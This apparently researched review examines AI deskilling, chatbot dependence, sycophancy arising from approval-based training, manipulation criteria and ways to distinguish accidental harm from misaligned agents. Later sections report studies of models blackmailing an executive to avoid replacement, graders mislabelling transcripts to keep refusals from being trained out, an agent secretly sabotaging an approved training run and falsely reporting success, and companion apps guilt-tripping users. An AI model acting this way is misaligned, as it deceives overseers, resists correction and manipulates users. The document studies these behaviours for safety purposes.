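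Evidence from a real workplace is also encouraging. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. As Cruces and colleagues summarise the results, agents using the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and the newest or least skilled resolved 30% to 34% more. When the software failed, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from the suggestions.

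Customer support may suit learning from AI suggestions because the same questions keep coming up. An agent has to read each suggested reply and decide whether to send it, so she repeatedly sees good answers to common problems. A programmer who pastes in one solution to one task doesn't get that repetition. New agents would also have improved with ordinary practice, so the estimate of the lasting benefit depends on how well the researchers separated the effect of the suggestions from the effect of practice.

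People may also neither lose nor gain skills when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data-science work with AI, but not once it was taken away. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants had not become weaker, but an employer could misjudge them badly by assuming that they had become data scientists.

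### Why a lower price is enough

An AI system can displace a worker without deliberately competing with her, because her employer only has to find that the work costs less without her.

Suppose a junior analyst who costs a firm $40 an hour takes three hours to draft a report, and a senior colleague who costs $80 an hour spends 15 minutes checking it. The report costs $140. An AI system produces a worse draft for $1, and the senior colleague needs 45 minutes to correct it. That report costs $61, so the firm saves $79 by using the system, even though the junior analyst writes better drafts. The system only has to be good enough that the firm saves more on drafting than it spends on extra corrections.

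The firm's goal is to spend less. It may even intend to displace her, because it saves money by not paying her for those three hours. The system doesn't need to have any goal that her dismissal serves. It would write the same draft if the firm kept her on and gave her other work.

A job usually consists of many tasks, so a worker can lose one without losing the job. If a firm's reports become cheaper, clients may order more of them, and the firm may need more people to check them. A lower price is enough to explain why a machine takes over a task. Whether employment falls depends on what else the workers can do and how much more of the product people want, so answering that question requires employment data.

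### How beginners lose their training

The calculation above left out the three hours of practice the junior analyst gets when she drafts a report. Suppose that practice makes her later work $100 more valuable. Because she may leave for another firm, her present employer expects to receive only $50 of that. The firm chooses the AI system because it saves $79 now and gives up only $50 of future value. But the full loss is $100, which is more than the saving. If every firm does the same, their choices can make sense for each of them and still leave the industry short of experienced analysts.

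In principle, she could pay for her own training. If she accepted $10 an hour less, the firm would save $30 on her three hours and would do slightly better by giving her the draft. She would gain too, since she can expect the other $50 of value later in her career. But a beginner may not be able to live on less, the law may set a minimum wage, and she may doubt that anyone will want analysts in ten years.

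People would then fail to form skills, and no test of the existing workforce could detect it, because the senior analysts would be as good as ever and the people who would have replaced them would be working elsewhere. Bainbridge reported the same concern about automated plants, except that the later generation she described still had jobs in the control room.

Beginners who do get hired may also learn less from their colleagues. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is quoted in Communications of the ACM arguing that AI speeds up senior engineers but can harm younger workers, who benefit from working alongside experts. In 12 of the 13 accounts in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, the juniors no longer ask senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, because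 the AI answers those questions. They still ask about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design. Most also said they learned less deeply than they would have by reading documentation and trying things out.

Those interviews can't show how much the juniors would otherwise have learned, and the change may not be all bad. A senior developer who no longer explains basic syntax has more time to discuss design, which is harder to learn from a manual. One participant valued having a tutor who would not give everyone the same answer. But a conversation about syntax also lets a senior colleague notice that a junior has misunderstood something larger, while the AI has only the question it receives.

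No study cited here has followed a profession long enough to show whether it ends up with fewer experts. The argument that it will holds only if beginners' tasks are good training and employers don't replace them with other training. Medicine suggests that employers could replace them, since hospitals already pay for supervised practice on work that a specialist could do faster alone. Firms that have never had to pay separately for training, because beginners learned through routine work, may be slow to start.

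### What the employment figures show

If employers are handing beginners' tasks to AI, employment should fall first among young workers in the occupations where AI can do the largest share of the work. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement, but they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

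The 19% gap does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. It would appear if the number of young people in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 89 while the number in the comparison group rose from 100 to 110. It could also appear without any dismissals, if firms hired fewer beginners as older ones moved on. Slower hiring matters as much as dismissals for the argument about training, because people who never start the job don't get the practice.

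Remote work is another possible explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, and many can be done from home. Beginners are harder to train at a distance, so firms that moved to remote work may have begun to prefer experienced staff. That would produce much the same gap between young and experienced workers in the same occupations. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare exposed jobs done in an office with exposed jobs done from home. If AI is responsible, the gap should appear in both. The timing could also help, since remote work spread in 2020 and ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, but firms may have taken years to adjust to either.

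Wu's September 2026 analysis finds no spike in unemployment among graduates. This is evidence against the idea that AI has already shut large numbers of young people out of work, but it is compatible with the 19% gap, because the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for a job and have none. A graduate who wanted to become a programmer and now manages a shop is employed. She has not been deskilled either, since she never had the skill. She affects the figures only by reducing the number of programmers in her age group by one.

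## Companionship and advice: how dependence can grow without a plan

Someone who has an AI system write an apology to her sister gets the apology, just as a firm that has one draft a report gets the report. But by writing the apology herself, she might have worked out what she was sorry for. To write it, she has to judge her own situation and notice where she was wrong. She also has to bear disagreement, because her sister will remember the quarrel differently, and repair the relationship in words her sister can accept. People learn these skills largely by trying them, often badly, with others who answer back.

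People can talk to a chatbot at any hour without offending it, and they rarely have to do anything for it in return. Many people ask general assistants for advice about their private lives, and some use companion chatbots such as Replika, which companies sell as a friend or partner. If people learn from awkward conversations as they do from hard homework problems, someone who talks mostly to a chatbot is missing practice. But she might also use it to rehearse a conversation she would otherwise have put off for years.

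Becoming dependent on a chatbot is different from losing an ability. A person who depends on a chatbot feels that she needs it and becomes distressed without it, but she may still be as good with people as she ever was. Another person could forget how to apologise without feeling attached to the software that writes his messages. Researchers have measured dependence, loneliness and contact with people much more often than ability.

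### How training on approval can favour flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers don't have to want it, because it can arise from the way they train assistants on human feedback:

1. People rate replies. Suppose the woman describes the quarrel, and one reply tells her that she was right and her sister is toxic, while another asks how her sister would describe what happened. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer the first.
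2. The developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict such ratings. It gives each reply a score, and the gap between two scores reflects how often people prefer one reply to the other. A split of 60 to 40 is odds of 1.5 to 1, which gives a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41.
3. The developer trains the assistant to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from the way it wrote before. In the standard formula, full training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.6. An assistant that flattered users in half of such conversations would now do so in 88% of them.

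The raters' mild preference becomes a strong tendency in the assistant. Replies that decide for the user can become more common in the same way, if people prefer a finished message to a question about what they want to say.

None of these steps requires a system that wants the woman to depend on it. The raters saw one exchange, not the six months that followed, so her dependence doesn't help explain why the assistant flatters her. In the same way, the loss of skill did not explain the answers of the tutor scored on approval.

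The example leaves out influences that work against flattery. Some raters dislike it, and developers also train assistants on written principles and on examples that other models produce. It would take evidence from a real product to show how far approval leads to flattery there.

### What people ask Claude for, and how they rate the answers

The largest study of this question comes from Sharma and colleagues, who drew the distinction discussed earlier between losing a skill and being disempowered. In January 2026 they reported on 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings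 were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone. It could distort her beliefs about reality, replace her value judgments with the assistant's, or lead her to act in ways that don't fit her own values. The table describes the conversations they rated moderate or severe.

| Kind of distortion | What the assistant most often did | How the conversation usually developed |
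|---|---|---|
| Reality | Confirmed what the user already believed, with flattery | The distortion grew |
| Value judgment | Passed verdicts on other people's character | Stayed about the same |
| Action | Wrote complete messages or plans for the user to carry out | Stayed about the same |

Severe potential for distorting reality was the most common of the three severe kinds, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

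Users had mostly asked for what Claude gave them. In one group of conversations about romance, they came back 50 to 100 times or more for the exact words to send, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying. According to a model-generated summary of this group, users did this without developing their own ability to communicate. But the summary was based only on the transcripts, which don't show how these people talked to others when Claude wasn't involved.

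Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what users value or what they did next. Sometimes, though, users' own words suggested that disempowerment had happened. About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that users had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% contained signs that they had acted against their values. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since people who regret a message may not go back and tell the chatbot.

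None of these figures measures a lost ability, because a woman who regrets sending a message may still be able to write a better one.

The study is more direct evidence about the first step of training, in which people rate replies. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, presumably because by then they had seen the result. Most ratings come before anyone can know the result, and a developer who trained only on those would reward the wrong replies. Still, the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows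 how the same users would have rated a less flattering answer.

The evidence at the second step is weaker than the 60-to-40 example would suggest. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude produce 32 replies to each. They then had a preference model of the kind used in training choose the best reply from larger and larger sets. If the model favoured disempowering replies, their share among its choices should have risen as the sets grew, but it changed little. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result suggests that this preference model, which Anthropic had trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, neither passed on the bias in users' ratings nor steered against disempowering replies.

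The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also grew between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. It grew within the riskiest topics too, so a shift towards personal topics can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic released new models around then, but the increase came gradually over several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or people may have sent fewer ratings to complain about plain mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any one cause.

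Sharma worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude and has an interest in low figures, and Anthropic's models graded the conversations. But outsiders can't access this data, and the company's researchers published results that reflect badly on its product. They also released their grading instructions, so researchers elsewhere could check whether other chatbots do better or worse.

### What happened when researchers assigned people to chatbots

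Lonely people may seek out chatbots, so randomised trials are better evidence of chatbots' effects than surveys of users. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, general social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group expressed a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, but this difference had gone by the end.

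With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest harm or benefit. It also recruited people willing to be paid to use a chatbot, and they may react differently from people who seek out an artificial partner. But the more vulnerable participants, who had poorer mental health or greater loneliness at the start, did not report a larger effect on their relationships than the others.

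In a larger trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. However, everyone used the chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

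The press and later papers often cite this trial for a different result. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to use it for longer, so longer use may not have been the cause. Someone whose relationship was breaking down that month, for example, would have had more reason both to talk to a chatbot and to feel lonely. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, so the trial is also little evidence about people who spend their evenings with a companion.

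Fang and colleagues randomised what people talked about and whether they typed or spoke. Those given a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. The lower dependence does not fit well with the idea that intimate conversation makes people dependent. People who spoke to the chatbot became less dependent than those who typed, whether its voice was neutral or emotionally engaging. However, these comparisons adjust for the time people spent with the chatbot, and the format affected that time, since people talked for longer than they typed. Such an adjustment can hide part of an effect or create a false one.

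*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a trial in which one group gave up AI for two weeks and the other for one day. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group (p = 0.028), and its members interacted more with other people. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected to feel better or arranged to see friends because they were taking part. The trial also covered all kinds of AI, including work tools.

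If the result is right, it suggests that participants had lost time with people more than social skill. Those who became more sociable within two weeks of giving up AI are unlikely to have forgotten how to be sociable. Chatbots had perhaps taken up time they would have spent with people, as a television series might.

### Wanting a chatbot more while enjoying it less

The clearest experimental evidence about dependence comes from chatbots that researchers deliberately made to seek closeness. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues report randomised trials with 3,534 people. They adjusted a model's internal activity along a direction associated with relationship-seeking to strengthen or weaken that behaviour. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but they showed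 more signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship. Addiction researchers regard wanting something more while liking it less as a sign that dependence may be developing. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to people's psychological or social health.

Enjoyment and attachment both peaked when the model sought closeness moderately, perhaps because people find an overeager companion tiresome. A developer who adjusted a chatbot by trial and error to please its users might therefore end up near the setting that makes them most attached, without measuring attachment. But the trial doesn't show that ordinary training leads to that setting, because Kirk and colleagues chose the settings themselves.

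Other results count against the idea that chatbots are unusually habit-forming. Four weeks after their trial ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had kept playing the word games or using Replika. Among those who replied, 62% of the word-game group had continued, compared with 22% of the Replika group. A word game has no goals of its own, so people can form a habit of using something that has none. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial in which Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to discuss personal matters with a chatbot every day. Participants became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to like spending time with other people more.

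A related worry is that people will follow AI advice whether or not it helps. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but had no lasting gain in well-being. People may give up some of their own judgment and get little in return, though they can take advice without becoming worse at deciding for themselves.

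### The ability nobody has tested

Social skill is not a main reported outcome in any of these trials. Fang and colleagues used questionnaires on loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence and problematic use. Guingrich and Graziano came closest to measuring it by asking people at the start and the end how socially competent they felt, but they do not report whether the answers changed. People's ratings of their own skill are also a poor substitute for a test, as the Turkish students showed when they misjudged their own learning.

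The nearest thing to direct evidence is an experiment by Cheng and colleagues. According to a summary by Sharma and colleagues, people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic AI became less willing to take steps to repair it. They may not have lost the ability. Someone who has just heard that she was entirely right has no reason to apologise, but she might do it well if a friend changed her mind the next day. If she hears the same thing after every quarrel for five years, she will have had little practice at apologising, but no one has followed people for that long.

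Researchers could test the ability much as they test fractions. They could record participants handling a staged disagreement with a stranger, then randomly assign them to several months with a flattering chatbot, a challenging one or none. Afterwards, participants would handle a new disagreement without a phone, and raters who didn't know which group each participant was in would judge how well participants listened, conceded fair points and reached a settlement. To test how well participants judge their own situations, researchers could ask each one to predict how a friend would describe a recent argument between the two of them, then compare the prediction with the friend's written account.

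Such a trial might find an improvement. Fang and colleagues had a model classify ChatGPT's typed messages, and it classified about 19% as suggesting something that would develop the user's social skills and 15% as suggesting a social activity. People may ignore these suggestions, but making them is quite different from telling a user that only the chatbot understands her.

### When "without intent" stops being true

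The claim that dependence can grow without intent is weakest where a company makes money from the time people spend with its product. Such a company has a goal that dependence serves, even if the model has none. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that AI companies have no apparent economic reason to encourage people to disengage. This is a little too strong, since each message costs the company money to process, so a customer who pays a flat fee is more profitable if she writes less. But she is also more likely to renew her subscription if she can't manage without the product.

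*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) offers four criteria for judging such cases: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists if influencing the user would increase the reward a system receives in training. The system may not act on that incentive, because training may be too short or the data too limited for it to discover that the influence increases its reward. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since a model can pick up manipulative phrases by imitating the human writing in its training data.

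Whether training gives an app an incentive to foster dependence can depend on the period over which its score is measured. Suppose a companion app can either flatter a user or draw her into a lively argument. On the first evening, she talks to it for 10 minutes if it flatters her and 12 minutes if it argues. After a month of flattery, she finds her friends tiresome by comparison, sees less of them and talks to the app for 20 minutes a day. After a month of argument, she still sees her friends and talks to the app for 12 minutes a day. The app will learn to argue if developers train it on the length of single conversations, but to flatter if they train it on daily use after a month.

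Her isolation explains the difference, just as the students' loss of skill did for the tutor scored on return visits. Scoring over a longer period therefore creates an incentive to isolate her, which developers can remove by scoring only the single conversation. Carroll and colleagues similarly observe that a system can't get someone addicted in one step but might do so over many.

Carroll and colleagues count a system as having intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A model could meet this condition by planning to keep the user talking tonight, even if it had no plan for her friendships. It would then have manipulated her on purpose, but her loss of practice with people would still be a side effect. Some philosophers require less. Carroll and colleagues cite Baron's view that a person manipulates someone if he intends to get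 his way and is reckless about how. On that view, a company, too, could be manipulative without wanting anyone to be lonely.

Companion chatbots' replies to goodbyes show how hard it is to assign intent. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six major companion apps. In five of them, the chatbot answered a user's goodbye with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or a description of physically holding the user back. These messages significantly increased engagement. The model may have copied them from fiction, training that rewarded time spent may have favoured them, or an employee may have written instructions to use them. The messages would read the same in all three cases, so identifying the cause would require seeing the training data, what training rewarded, and the instructions. A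 few more minutes of chat also does not show that a user has lost an ability.

Manipulation isn't always covert. A user can see that a chatbot is guilt-tripping her and may stay anyway. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), Franklin, Tomei and Gorman accept covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but use guilt trips to argue that relying on it can mislead. With dependence, the hidden part is more likely to be the score used to choose the chatbot's behaviour. A user can recognise flattery and still not know that a company selected it because people like her come back more often.

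As with the student's marks, judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A man who sees fewer friends after a year with a companion app may have moved to a new city, and without the app he might have been even lonelier.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that when a system can't have intentions of its own, we could impute them from the intentions of its designers or users, the product's purpose, or its foreseeable effects. Treating foreseeable effects as intended would be too broad for the question here, because almost any widely used product has some foreseeable bad effect. The paper compares this option to negligence. Carroll and colleagues also make clear that talking about a system's intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

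"Without intent" is therefore a fair description of an assistant trained on approval of single replies, as long as nobody chose that score for the dependence it might cause. The description is doubtful for a companion trained on long-term use, because dependence then helps to explain what the model learns. Whether the company intended the dependence is a separate question and, as with the tutor, the answer depends on why its staff chose that score. The records of their product tests may contain evidence of this, such as a note that they preferred one version because isolated users talked to it for longer.

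## How to tell this harm apart from harm by a misaligned agent

A company can search its own records to find out why it chose a score. Schools and customers usually can't, but they can experiment by changing how people use the system, replacing the model inside it, or trying to stop the harm and watching how the system responds. Any one of these experiments can mislead, so whoever judges the case should combine them where possible.

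### Change the use and keep the model

If a school suspects that an AI tutor is weakening its students' abilities, it can keep the same model and change how students use it. For example, the software could hide each answer until the student has typed an attempt. If students then do as well on unaided tests as they would have without the tutor, the way they had been using it caused the loss, and the school can prevent that loss without a new model.

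This doesn't rule out a harmful goal, because removing the opportunity for a harm prevents the harm whether or not the system was pursuing it. For example, an agent that threatens people by email will stop if it loses its email account, but that wouldn't show that email was to blame.

Developers who change the interface can also change the system's goal by accident, because they often state goals in the model's instructions. In the Turkish school trial, the instructions for the version that gave hints included a new aim as well as a ban on full solutions. Hiding the answers in software avoids this problem because it leaves the model's instructions unchanged.

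If the harm continues, the school has learned little. Students may have opened another chatbot, or the change may have been too small.

### Change the model and keep the use

The school could instead replace the model with an equally capable one that has different goals, and keep the interface, the instructions and the students' habits the same. If the harm continues, the old model's goals were not needed to produce it.

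The new model has to be equally capable, because a weaker tutor might do less harm only because it can't solve some problems, leaving students to solve them on their own.

It is harder to find a model whose goals differ in the right way. A rival company's product may have similar goals, since most developers train their assistants partly on human approval. Replacing the tutor scored on return visits with the one scored on approval would change nothing, because both give the same answers. A school would learn only that the loss didn't depend on the first tutor's goal, so removing that goal would not protect anyone. It could not conclude that the loss had never served a goal.

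The best replacement is the same model trained differently, which usually only the developer can provide. If the harm then disappears, the difference in training caused the change, though perhaps by affecting something other than the model's goals, such as the length or readability of its answers.

Sometimes changing either the model or how it is used removes the harm. Suppose students score 45 when their school uses a model trained to increase return visits and lets it give answers. They score 60 if the school bans answers, or if it switches to a model trained to raise exam marks, which gives hints even when it is allowed to give answers. The loss then depends on both the model and the use, and the school can change whichever is easier. An experiment that tried only one change would not show that the other also works.

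### Try to stop the harm

A system with a goal tries another way to reach it when one is blocked, so an evaluator can block one way and see what the system does. Suppose a school restricts an AI tutor to giving hints. A tutor that gains nothing from students' dependence has no reason to get around the restriction to preserve it. A tutor that was trying to keep students dependent might give hints while teachers were checking and full answers at other times.

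Harm can continue after people try to correct it even if the AI isn't misaligned. In the trial across 19 universities, one instructor rewrote the prompt several times and the assistant still gave away answers, most likely because it followed instructions badly. There would be more reason to suspect misalignment if it had given away answers mainly when nobody was checking, or had found a new way to do so after each rewrite. People can also keep the harm going. If students get around the restriction, or the company lifts it because usage fell, the goal behind the continued harm may be the students' or the company's.

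A judge should also block the system from doing something harmless and compare its responses. A coding agent that tries another method after every failed step may work around a rule that protects trainees just as it works around a missing file. If it tries equally hard in both cases, its persistence doesn't show that it has a goal of keeping the trainees unskilled. A lack of resistance also doesn't prove that a system has no harmful goal, since it may not have noticed the attempt to stop it, may have been unable to resist, or may have recognised a test.

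A more precise experiment keeps the task the same and changes the consequences the system expects from its choice. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* with AI models that graded other models' behaviour. The graders read 18 transcripts in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help maintain a surveillance system. They only had to label whether Claude had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

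In one condition, the model was told in the prompt that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train such behaviour out of future models. In another, it was told they would use those labelled "compliant" this way. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls in the first condition and 3.3% in the second. The transcripts were identical, so the expected effect on training explains most of the errors. This behaviour comes close to the definition of intent used earlier, since the model mostly gave the false label when that would keep the refusals from being trained out.

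Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls in the first condition, but also in 27.8% of calls when the prompt mentioned no consequence. Some graders had apparently read the question loosely and counted an ethical refusal as obedience to a higher rule. Without the second figure, a reader would have blamed the goal for these errors too.

The graders did not have to lie. When Lynch and colleagues added an option to decline, Opus 4.8 usually took it, but still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls in the first condition. Without that option, four models from other companies gave the wrong label in only 1% to 14% of calls in the first condition. However, this comparison between companies is unfair because Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to care about.

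### The blackmail study

The best-known evidence of agentic misalignment comes from an earlier study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which Lynch and co-authors published with Anthropic in June 2025. They tested 16 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In the main scenario, as described in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), a model worked inside a fictional company and could read its emails. The emails it read showed that the company was about to replace it and that the person behind the decision was having an affair.

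In the study, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The study, as quoted by NDTV, also found that every model leaked confidential documents at least some of the time, and that models could misbehave in these ways without a self-preservation motive.

The blackmail differs from the homework assistant's answers because the model made the threat in order to stay in service. If the model would have ignored the affair had its position been safe, it intended the threat as a means to that end. Replacing one of these five models with another would have changed little, but this doesn't show that goals were irrelevant. All five behaved badly in the same situation, so none was a suitable replacement for testing whether goals mattered.

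The researchers acknowledged that they had made the models choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer other options. They called a more extreme scenario, in which a model could let an executive die, "extremely contrived".

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute go further. They compare this kind of research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, which relied on striking anecdotes and lacked proper controls. They object that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so it shows little about how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. They also argue that a model can play many roles, so its behaviour in one role doesn't show how it behaves otherwise, just as playing a gangster doesn't show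 how an actor behaves offstage.

Summerfield and colleagues propose comparing alarming scenarios with dull ones of the same form. For example, a model told both to finish a task and to shut down may waver between the two, but so may a model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) points out that the 2025 study tested whether agents would turn against a company's legitimate interests, but not whether they would serve a company that was breaking the law.

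These criticisms mainly concern how common the behaviour is. An agent playing a blackmailer can still send a real threat if it has a working email account, and the threat is still a means to an end. But whether the agent is playing a role matters for predicting what it will do elsewhere and deciding how to retrain it.

### What newer models do

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) partly support the critics in a longer technical account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*. They think Claude 4 treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI characters in the fiction it had learned from. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, with few examples of tool use. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when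 the AI in the story was not named Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues also retrained Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it again on the same kinds of scenario. Training on examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. This experiment is close to the ideal test, which changes the model while keeping its use the same. Most of the misbehaviour disappeared, so what the model had learned to do was part of the cause, and retraining was an effective remedy.

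A perfect score does not show that the newer models are safe. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Lynch and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Anthropic says its audits can't yet rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

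The problem has also occurred outside simulations. *‘Significant loss of control’*, in the Hindustan Times, recounts how laboratories' agents exceeded their authorised scope on real systems in 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

### Three cases

The first case is a tutor that answers every question, where the evidence points to the way students used it as the source of the harm. When the Turkish trial kept the same model but instructed it to give only hints, the loss in exam scores almost disappeared, so there is no sign that the tutor resisted its instructions. Nobody has run the matching experiment, which would keep the instructions and use an equally able model with different goals. The fractions experiments come closest, since they also found a loss with a newer model, GPT-5,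 but OpenAI made both models and may have trained them towards similar goals.

A companion app tuned for return visits is harder to judge, and no study cited here has run these experiments on one. The app in the earlier example learned to flatter its user because she used it more once she saw less of her friends. A daily time limit might bring her back to her friends, but it would not show that the app was harmless, just as closing a blackmailer's email account would not show that the blackmailer was harmless. Retraining the model on the length of single conversations, while keeping the same interface and habits, would be more informative. If the app then stopped flattering her and she kept seeing her friends, the original training on return visits explained the harm.

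A fixed script could send the manipulative goodbye messages described earlier whenever a user tries to leave, so the messages alone don't show that the app is resisting. A judge could check whether the app changes tactics when guilt fails. She could also have half of her test users say they are leaving to see a friend and the other half say they are leaving to do the laundry. If the app pressures both groups equally, it is trying to prolong the conversation. If it puts more pressure on those seeing a friend, it may be trying to isolate the user, though the judge should try other wordings before concluding this.

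The third case is an agent that conceals its actions. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project to remove certain abilities from another AI model. Gemini objected, and the project lead overruled it. It wrote in its reasoning that the team would notice if it cancelled the training run, and would restart it. So it secretly made a change that left the run with no effect, then reported success. It admitted this only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved files.

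Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Another company's model hid an intervention once. The other ten models never hid one in 200 runs, though several intervened without permission and told the team. Using a different model in the same scenario therefore removed most of the concealment. Gemini also looked for another approach after its open objections failed, which is good evidence of a goal.

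Some doubts remain. Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario partly against Gemini, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. Gemini wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Restricting Gemini's access to the files would have prevented this sabotage, but it used other methods in other runs, so blocking one might not have been enough.

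| Case | Evidence of a goal that the harm serves | What removes the harm | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-giving tutor | None found | Giving hints, or requiring an attempt first | Student, school, developer |
| Companion app tuned for return visits | Its training score rewards dependence; the model's own goal is unknown | Changing the score; a time limit may help | Company, and to some extent the user |
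| Agent that conceals its actions | It changed its approach after its objection failed, and hid the result | Different training; narrower permissions limit the damage | Developer, and whoever grants the permissions |

### When people can no longer check the agent

A workplace can suffer both harms at once, because people who supervise an agent need many of the skills they stop practising when they use it. Bainbridge's plant operators had the same problem, but their machines did not produce written summaries of what they had done, as AI agents can. Supervisors often rely on these summaries and need to know enough to question them.

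*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reviews evidence that this checking is often weak. Experienced developers who supervised coding agents tended to assume that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who approve one request after another also stop reading them closely. Much of this could be tiredness or habit. The paper suggests planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Testing the same reviewers again after a week away from the agent would help separate tiredness from lost skill.

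The paper also describes how weak supervision could get worse without anyone intending it. Suppose a company trains its agent on reviewers' approvals. Tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the agent learns to write more of them, and the reviewers find even less to question. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

Supervisors could lose the knowledge they need to catch sabotage like Gemini's. The project lead uncovered that sabotage by asking whether the run had used the approved files and whether the summary had left out any changes. A supervisor who didn't know that a run could load the wrong file would have had no reason to ask, and might have accepted the report. However, an AI system played the project lead, so the simulation does not show how often real supervisors would ask these questions.

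None of the studies cited here measured whether people who have lost a skill to AI overlook more misalignment. The closest evidence is the experiment with programmers learning Trio, where the gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding errors. People who can't find an accidental error are unlikely to find a deliberate one that an agent has tried to hide. How much a given loss of skill weakens supervision is unknown.

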